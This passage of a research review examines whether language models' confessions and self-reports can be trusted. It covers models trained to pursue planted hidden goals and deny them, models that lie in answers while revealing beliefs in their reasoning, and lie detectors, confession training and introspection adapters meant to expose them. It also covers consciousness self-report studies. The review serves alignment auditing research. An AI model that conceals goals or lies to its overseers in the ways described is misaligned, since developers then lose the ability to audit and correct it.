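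The early confessions are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem, because a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's flattery can confess by repeating them. Models trained only on demonstrations confessed less readily.

### What direct questions achieve

Cooney and colleagues gave a list of yes/no questions to the open copy of Anthropic's model and to an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with no planted goal. They write that the ordinary model falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions, but they describe five false confessions. Their table has only 21 questions, and the ordinary model falsely confessed on four of them. The table omits the fifth confession, in which the model said it had been trained to conceal information about its motivations. The count is therefore 4 of 21 on the published answers, or 5 of 22 if that was the missing question. The ordinary model's answers were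 also inconsistent, since it said that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective".

The model with the planted goal did no better. Answering 11 of the questions truthfully required a confession, and the model confessed on three. The ordinary model said yes to four of the same 11. The trained model also falsely claimed to have a secret objective of taking over the world. With one answer per question, the difference between three and four is too small to be meaningful, but nothing suggests that the confessions came from knowledge of the goal.

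Cooney and colleagues doubt that the trained model can introspect on its objective. If it can't, its eight false denials were not lies, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag them. But its developers had also trained it not to disclose its objective, which could produce the same denials in a model that knew what its objective was.

To study denials that are clearly lies, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state the hidden fact in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model has learned that its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine "allée". When asked the user's gender, it reasons that it knows but should not say, then answers that it has no information.

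The researchers tried several lie detectors on these models. One used a probe while the model answered the question "did you lie?" Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, was 0.81 when ordinary models lied on instruction and 0.65 for the trained models. Two older detectors scored 0.52 and 0.50 on the trained models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A separate language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. When a model gives a denial and its chain of thought isn't revealing, a developer therefore has no reliable way to tell whether the model is lying or doesn't know.

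### How much a confession is worth

False confessions matter more when hidden goals are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, that 80% of those admit it when asked, and that 18% of the other 950 falsely confess. There will be 40 true confessions and 171 false ones, so only about 19% of confessions will be true. If 2% of the 950 falsely confess instead, there will be 19 false confessions, and about 68% of confessions will be true.

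The two false-confession rates in the example are close to ones that Cooney and colleagues measured by asking ordinary models about four AuditBench behaviours that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions about each behaviour, and two newer Qwen models on 0–2.5%. The match with the example is loose because these are shares of questions rather than of models. Asking a model more questions also makes it more likely to falsely confess at least once. If an ordinary model falsely confesses on 2% of questions and its errors are independent, about 18% of such models will confess at least once in ten questions. Even if every model with a hidden goal also confessed at least once, only about 22% of the models that confessed would have a hidden goal.

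The 80% confession rate is probably too high for a model trained not to confess. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), by Prasanna, Tay and Westover, one group of AuditBench models confessed in only 22% of their answers, even under the most direct of three prompts. At that rate, and with 2% false confessions, a confession would be right about 37% of the time. A denial would lower the chance of a hidden goal only from 5% to 4%.

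### Training models to confess

Developers can try to train models to confess truthfully more often. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual errors, then tested whether it would also admit hidden goals. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. In each example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model answered honestly. None of the 770 examples mentioned goals.

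In the tests, the researchers gave the model an ordinary task and a hidden goal, and told it to keep the goal secret. In one test, it had to book flights for conference visitors but use only American Airlines, however expensive. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had been pursuing a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and when it had no hidden goal, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. When asked follow-up questions, the retrained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the goal, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The retrained model still pursued the hidden goals as successfully as before retraining.

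This training made the model more willing to disclose its goal. The goal was written in its instructions, so the model could find it by reading them. In another test, the original GPT-4.1 did the tasks and the retrained model answered questions about the transcripts. The retrained model detected hidden goals almost as well as when it had done the tasks itself, though it recovered fewer details, so its ability to detect them mostly didn't depend on having done the task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn a goal from examples without being able to put it into words, and that their method would not help in that case. The retrained model also became less likely to follow its developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them (61% of the time, down from 72%). It may therefore be more candid partly because it is less likely to obey the instruction to keep the goal secret,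 although Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause.

A variation of the experiment suggests that the model had learned to say what it believed, rather than what was true. Li and colleagues chose hard questions on which GPT-4.1 was consistently and confidently wrong. When they trained it to call its answers true or false according to the facts, most of the effect on hidden goals disappeared. When they trained it to answer according to what it believed, much of the effect returned, even though this meant calling wrong answers true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. Rewarding true answers can produce a model that is dishonest in situations unlike its training. This is a problem for developers because they can often check whether an answer is true but can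 rarely check what a model believes.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a confession after each answer. They rewarded honest confessions separately from answers, so admitting to cheating didn't lower a model's reward for its answer. Dietz, Wale and colleagues report in *Split Personality Training* (2026) that these confessions missed little of the misbehaviour.

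Researchers can use censored models to test elicitation methods on secrets that nobody planted for research. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. Training two Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects made their answers more truthful. The models could also judge whether their own answers were false nearly as well as an uncensored model could. No method removed all the false answers. The results may also not carry over to hidden goals, because a model can learn historical facts from its training data but usually cannot learn its own goals that way.

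### A second personality that reviews the first

Dietz and colleagues trained an adapter to make a model review its own answers honestly. The adapter is off while the model answers, so training it cannot change the answers. Afterwards, software switches the adapter on and inserts a sentence stating, for example, that the model's personality has changed and it can now review its answer honestly. The model then writes a review and a verdict of pass or fail.

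To make training examples, the researchers had a model do each task twice, once under neutral instructions and once under instructions that encouraged a fault such as flattery. A second model saw both versions and wrote the reviews, so it could identify what had influenced an answer even when a reader could not have known from that answer alone.

The researchers then tested the method on the open copy of Anthropic's model:

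| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, before training | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model itself, with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The 50-point gap between the last two rows overstates the model's advantage over an outsider, because the ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer. A fairer comparison would be an ordinary Llama with an adapter trained on the same examples. The content of the reviews is better evidence. They often named the particular fictional bias that the model had exploited, although no bias appeared in the adapter's training examples. When asked about its behaviour in other languages, with no earlier conversation to draw on, the model reported that it asked for tips in German and added colour words in Spanish.

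These results count against Cooney's doubt, at least for the separate biases. The model could put information about them into words, so when it denied them earlier, it was probably unwilling rather than unable to report them. But it had also read documents about the biases, so it may have been recalling facts from those documents.

Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the reviews depended on the model's own reasoning. They trained Gemma 3 12B to review its own answers, then swapped the biased and neutral instructions in the test conversations, which lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. When they trained and tested Gemma on answers written by a Qwen model, where it had none of its own reasoning to use, the same swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. They call this estimate approximate, and it assumes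 that Gemma's answers and Qwen's differ in no other relevant way.

The adapters were bad at catching invented statistics unless they were trained on examples. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false. If so, even a model that reliably reports what it represents as false would not report the invented number.

### Access or willingness

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on descriptions of their own behaviour. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, giving each a known behaviour, such as always choosing the cheapest home or making errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter to make any of the copies describe its own behaviour, and attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on.

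An AI investigator questioned each AuditBench model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58% for their best one, which gives a model many text openings to continue. The adapter's lead may therefore be small. When attached to the open copy of Anthropic's model, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without it. It never brought out the goal that explained all 52 habits, which was to please reward models.

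The adapter also produced many false confessions. When applied to an ordinary Llama, it often described behaviours from its own training examples. Adding harmless behaviours to those examples reduced its accuracy in describing harmful AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, apparently because the training had biased it towards describing harmless ones. This bias resembles the presuppositions that Hurlburt tries to remove from his participants, but the researchers introduced it through their training examples.

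Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out an ability that models already have, because very small changes are enough. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed pattern to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. This fits a gain in willingness, but two of their cases suggest a gain in access as well. Two AuditBench models that had learned their behaviours from demonstrations never admitted them under questioning, but described them in 22% and 26% of answers with the adapter. Prasanna and colleagues note that models trained on demonstrations rarely describe their behaviour even before anyone has trained them to hide it, so reluctance is unlikely to explain why these two never did. The adapter probably improved their access to information that was already in the network.

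Prasanna and colleagues used distillation instead of training for candour. In distillation, a student model is trained on the outputs of a teacher model. The teachers were 14 AuditBench models that had learned behaviours from documents and then learned to hide those behaviours. The students were copies of the original Llama, trained only on the teachers' replies to everyday requests. Under the most direct prompt, the students confessed to the teacher's hidden behaviour in 65% of answers at the best point in their training, compared with 22% for the teachers. Removing training replies that openly showed the behaviour made no significant difference. The students apparently picked up knowledge of the behaviour more readily than the habit of hiding it.

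As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that had no hidden behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, its student falsely confessed at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, building emotional bonds with users and promoting itself, the rate was 16.5%. When pressed to name a goal, the student tended to invent one about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. Confessions of this kind therefore deserve less trust, because they are hard to tell from confabulations.

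The method did much worse with teachers whose secrecy training had penalised confessions as well as rewarding denials. These teachers confessed in 0.3% of answers and their students in 7%. The teachers may still have had access to information about their hidden behaviour but become better at concealing it, and passed that on to their students. Prasanna and colleagues lean towards thinking that the teachers had lost much of this access. When they used natural language autoencoders to describe the teachers' activations at the start of a confession, the descriptions named the hidden behaviour 5–6% of the time, compared with 32–41% for the teachers in the main experiment. Autoencoders often invent details, but that would not easily explain such a large difference. If Prasanna and colleagues are right, penalising a model for confessing can remove the information that any later honesty training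 would need, while leaving the hidden behaviour in place.

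## Whether checked reports vouch for unchecked ones

Researchers could score the AuditBench models' confessions because they had planted the behaviours themselves. Nobody plants the goals of an ordinary assistant, so its developers have nothing to compare its reports with. If they trust those reports because the model did well on questions with known answers, they are relying on an argument with several steps:

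1. The model reports accurately on itself where researchers know the truth.
2. The same process produces its reports on matters that researchers can't check.
3. Training made the model accurate by improving that process, and did not merely teach it the answers.
4. So its reports on the other matters are probably accurate too.

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) used this argument to propose a way of investigating whether AI systems have desires, pain or other states that would matter morally. They suggested training a model on questions about itself whose answers researchers can check, such as whether it could do a certain task or which part of a prompt most influenced its answer. Researchers would then test the model on categories of question left out of the training. If a model trained to report its uncertainty could also report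 what it was representing internally, it might have learned to apply concepts to itself in general, including the concept of desire.

As a control, researchers would train a second copy of the model on similar questions that aren't about itself, such as how accurately people or systems in general answer school maths questions. They would then ask both copies whether they have desires. If the first answers yes 60% of the time and the second 30%, the odds of a yes are 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. Perez and Long would read a ratio above 1 as introspective evidence that the model has desires. But training on questions about itself might also make the first copy more likely to claim inner states of any kind, which would raise the ratio whether or not it had desires. Perez and Long are not confident that their approach will work, and acknowledge that the training could alter the states it is meant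 to reveal.

Better results on the checked questions add little to our confidence in the unchecked reports. Suppose a model answers 95% of checkable yes/no questions about itself correctly, and there is a 50% chance that the same process produces its reports about its goals. Suppose also that those reports are right 95% of the time if the process is the same, and half the time if it is different. We should then expect 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5% of them to be right. Perfect scores on the checked questions would raise this only to 75%. Raising the chance of a shared process to 90%, with the checked score still at 95%, would raise it to 90.5%.

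### Calibrating introspection in people

Psychologists make a similar inference whenever they accept someone's report of an experience. In a 2022 survey that Perez and Long cite, consciousness scientists generally preferred people's own reports to behavioural or neural measures of whether they had consciously seen something.

It is hard to say what justifies this preference. A technician calibrates a thermometer against another instrument she already trusts. But according to a claim Zakharova quotes, every measure of consciousness other than introspection derives directly or indirectly from it. A brain signal counts as a sign of conscious seeing because people who show it report seeing something, so using the signal to validate their reports would be circular.

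The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1997 that scientists may use introspective reports as evidence even if no public method can validate introspection. Memory is similar, since nobody can check a memory without relying on another memory at some point. Goldman's argument answers the complaint that using introspection at all is unscientific, but it doesn't help a researcher decide which reports to believe.

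The philosopher Maja Spener has proposed calibrating introspection through abilities that depend on it. If someone could succeed at a task only by judging her own experience correctly, her success is evidence that she judges it correctly. For example, a patient at the optician's says which lens makes the letters look sharper, and the optician then tests whether she can read smaller letters with it. If she can, that supports her reports of blur, but it gives little support to her account of why she married her husband, because choosing a lens doesn't depend on knowing that.

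The circularity is only partial for reports of goals and reasons, because these affect behaviour that other people can observe. But each observation covers only some situations.

### The dispute over imageless thought

Early psychologists tried to make introspection reliable by training their observers. From 1901, a group around Oswald Külpe in Würzburg studied what people experience during simple judgments and difficult thinking. Karl Marbe had observers lift two weights, say which was heavier and describe what they had experienced. The observers reported various images and sensations, but nothing that seemed to be the judgment itself. Karl Bühler asked harder questions, such as whether an observer understood an aphorism, and then had the observer describe the moments before answering. His observers often described thoughts that came without any image, word or sensation.

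Edward Titchener, at Cornell, held that thoughts consist of images and sensations, and his observers reported them where the Würzburg observers had reported none. He wrote that he pictured even the concept of meaning, as the blue-grey tip of a kind of scoop digging into a dark mass.

Inexperience could not explain the difference. Külpe was one of Bühler's observers, and Titchener's students practised from a long laboratory manual. Some exercises in the manual had answers that the instructor could calculate before the student reported them. For example, when two loud tones sound together, a listener can learn to hear a faint third tone whose frequency is the difference between them, so tones of 1,000 and 800 hertz produce one of 200. A student who reported the right pitch had learned to pick out a faint sound. That skill did not guarantee that she could tell whether an image had accompanied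 her understanding of a sentence, and nobody could calculate the answer to check her report.

More training did not settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about what a well-trained observer would report. Titchener thought the Würzburg observers had stated what their thoughts were about instead of describing the experience of thinking, a mistake that training was supposed to remove. A defender of Würzburg could reply that the Cornell observers had learned to look for images until they found some. Further practice in either laboratory would make its observers agree more with each other, but an outsider could not tell whether they were becoming more accurate.

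Both laboratories may also have been right about their own observers, since people might differ in how much they think in pictures. Monson and Hurlburt argued in 1993 that the observers had described much the same experiences and that the theorists had disagreed about how to interpret them. If so, the descriptions deserve more trust than the dispute suggests, but the training still failed to produce an agreed answer to the laboratories' question.

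### How training changes what models say about themselves

Developers also train language models in what to report. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, measured the effect of this training with a questionnaire of 48 statements. They chose the statements based on patterns in how models answer, because questionnaires written for people may measure something else in a model. Scale A covers distress, loss of control and risky ambitions, with claims such as "gaining power is one of my ambitions". Scale B covers warmth, absorption and meaning, with claims such as "even little things can make me happy". Scores run from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

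The researchers gave the questionnaire to 206 open models and got enough usable answers from 183. For 67 models, they could compare the base version, which had learned only to predict text, with the version that its developers had then trained as an assistant:

| | Scale A (distress and risky ambitions) | Scale B (warmth and meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change after assistant training | +0.04 | +0.20 |
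| Pattern of changes | From −0.39 to +0.41, depending on the model | Rose in 62 of 67 models |
| Correlation with model size, base models | +0.11 | not given |
| Correlation with model size, assistants | −0.42 | not given |

In one Qwen model, agreement with the statements on scale A fell from 0.47 to 0.08. Plisiecki and colleagues propose that assistant training gives nearly every model a warm description of itself and, separately, stops some models, especially large ones, from claiming troubling states. They conclude that self-reports mainly reveal response policies set by training.

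Plisiecki and colleagues also asked models to answer as a typical person would. Among 41 models in an earlier round, the quarter that claimed the least distress scored 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a person. The quarter that claimed the most scored 0.54 and 0.58. Plisiecki and colleagues read the larger gap in the first group as a sign that those models withhold claims about themselves that they readily make for others. But a model that truthfully reported no distress would show the same gap.

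The changes after training are better evidence for their view, though training might have changed the models as well as their answers. Assistants do behave more warmly than base models, so part of the rise on scale B could accurately describe their behaviour. Plisiecki and colleagues leave open whether models with lower scores on scale A also behave differently. They cite Contreras's 2026 study of 25 models, in which self-report scores mostly did not predict what the models did in open-ended tasks.

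The models being compared also differ in format as well as training. The researchers had to give base models a plain prompt and restrict their answers to numbers, but they gave assistants the usual chat template, the markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) found that this template alone made eight small assistants say "I'm just an AI" more often and "I feel" less often. Format might therefore explain some of the changes on scale A. If the template affected ratings as it affected these phrases, it would have lowered scores on scale B, so it is unlikely to explain their rise. The correlation with size among assistants doesn't depend on comparing formats, but the researchers had not predicted it and say it needs confirming.

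These results make it less likely that one process produces both checkable and uncheckable reports. When developers train a model to estimate its chance of answering correctly, they can reward estimates that match how often it is correct. When they train it to say whether it wants power, they reward an answer they find acceptable without knowing whether it is true. Training the model to make better estimates would not obviously change its answer about power.

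The two kinds of report also differ in stability. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) reports that models' repeated accounts of subjective experience varied more than their answers to philosophical questions, which varied more than their answers to checkable questions. The three groups did not overlap. These differences may partly reflect how many answers each question allows, but they are a reason not to treat the checkable answers as representative of the rest.

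### Denials in 115 models

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) argues that training a model to deny its inner states makes it untrustworthy about everything else. The study covers 4,595 conversations with 115 models, about 40 per model. In each conversation, the experimenter asked the model which creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, then had it write the piece. Afterward, the experimenter asked it to describe the quality of its thinking during the task and to rate that quality on 16 scales, such as from "simulated" to "authentic". Another language model judged whether each reply contained a denial of having preferences or experience.

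Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experience in 18% of the later surveys. When a model had denied having preferences, it went on to deny experience in 52–63% of surveys, compared with 10–16% otherwise. Much of this difference could come from a few models that nearly always deny both. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models gave denials 82–95% of the time at both stages, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied preferences in 5% of conversations but denied experience in 85% of surveys. Those answers could be consistent, because a system could have preferences without experiencing anything.

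The large differences between companies fit Plisiecki's view that training sets these answers. DeTure's argument also requires the denials to be false, and the evidence for that is weak. Models that denied having preferences still produced a writing prompt, often about thresholds, archives or silence, and a language model that read 100 of these prompts judged them a vivid portrait of a self. But a program that picked topics at random would also produce a prompt when asked. The models that denied preferences chose themes of consciousness less often than the others (31% against 53%), which does not suggest a suppressed interest in the subject. Plunkett's method of recording many choices between fixed options would better test whether a model has a preference that it denies.

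DeTure accepts that the study has no ground truth and measures the coherence of reports, not their accuracy. DeTure also leaves for future work whether denials of consciousness make a model's other reports worse. The claim that they do is based on experiments with emergent misalignment, where the researchers knew that the training examples were bad, whereas a denial of consciousness may be true.

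DeTure infers from bad reports in one area that reports in other areas are bad too. This is the reverse of Perez and Long's inference, but it also assumes that the same process produces both sets of reports. Plisiecki and colleagues found that models avoid claiming experiences in the first person rather than the topic of experience itself. If the denials follow such a narrow rule, they are weak evidence of how accurately the model reports its confidence or its reasons.

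### Misjudging what can be checked

The argument also depends on models being accurate where someone can check, and often they aren't. In quick experiments for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the background instructions that normally tell them. The models correctly named their family but not their size or version. They also tended to underestimate their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own score on an index of general capability.

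Letting the models search the web and test themselves with code barely changed their estimates. Most changes occurred after a model worked out when its training text ended and inferred that it must be a later release. Variengien suggests that models' ideas of themselves come more from text about earlier AI systems than from their own behaviour.

A model that doesn't know its version number isn't failing at introspection, because its computations need not represent its name. The ability estimates are more troubling, because they concern what the model can do, and the model should have corrected them by testing itself. Perez and Long also proposed training models to recognise their own writing, and models do badly at this too. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), only four of ten models ever named themselves as the author of a text, and their accuracy was rarely better than chance.

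A self-report may also be correct without self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* showed 12 models the exact questions from a range of behavioural tests and asked how they would behave. Their predictions correlated 0.24 with what they did. When the researchers asked them instead to predict the behaviour of capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a given model's behaviour, at 0.35. A developer who saw only the 0.24 might credit the model with some insight into itself, when general knowledge of AI assistants would explain the correlation.

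### What can still carry over

One reply is to draw a narrower conclusion from the checked reports. If a model has accurately reported 50 trained preferences, that is some reason to trust its report of a similar, unchecked preference, and Plunkett's models did get better at reporting preferences they had not been trained to have. Training models to admit factual errors also made them more willing to admit goals written in their instructions. That is a broader generalization, but it concerns willingness to disclose goals the models could already read.

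Accuracy carries over less well between kinds of report. *Strangers to Themselves* trained four models on records of their own behaviour. Training a model on how often it did something in a type of situation improved its predictions of such rates, but not its predictions when it saw the exact questions. Training on single prompts helped it predict its answers to single prompts, but not its general tendencies. The paper suggests that a model computes its answer to a prompt when it processes that prompt, so training can teach it to report a property of that answer. No single computation contains how often the model would give in to pressure across a thousand conversations, so training can only give it a fact to look up. A standing goal may be more like that rate than like an answer to one prompt.

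Another reply is to combine checks. Perez and Long propose checking whether a model's reports stay consistent across contexts, whether similar models agree, whether the reports survive contrary evidence, and whether plausible internal states cause them. Suppose a report about a goal starts with an even chance of being right, and a right report is three times as likely as a wrong one to pass each of three checks. If the checks err independently, passing all three raises the odds to 27 to 1, or 96%. If they always err together, the second and third add nothing, and the odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%.

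Tests of consistency and tests of agreement between models are likely to err together, because models repeating a script learned from shared training text would pass both. Evidence from activations depends less on the script, provided that researchers did not use the same reports to decide what the activations meant.

Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare, takes a more modest position. *Internal experience machines* summarises Eleos's 2025 case against relying on models' reports about their welfare. Eleos argues that there is no strong independent evidence that models have the relevant states, and that no known mechanism would let them report those states reliably if they did. Even if models can introspect, it adds, a given report may not come from introspection. Eleos still interviews models because their answers can reveal warning signs and things to improve, but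 it treats those answers as one input among many.

An interview can raise red flags without meeting the conditions of the argument from checked reports, since a red flag only has to be a reason to investigate. Reassuring answers are weaker evidence. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. A model's training would also lead us to expect it to say that it would never deceive its developers, whether or not that is true.
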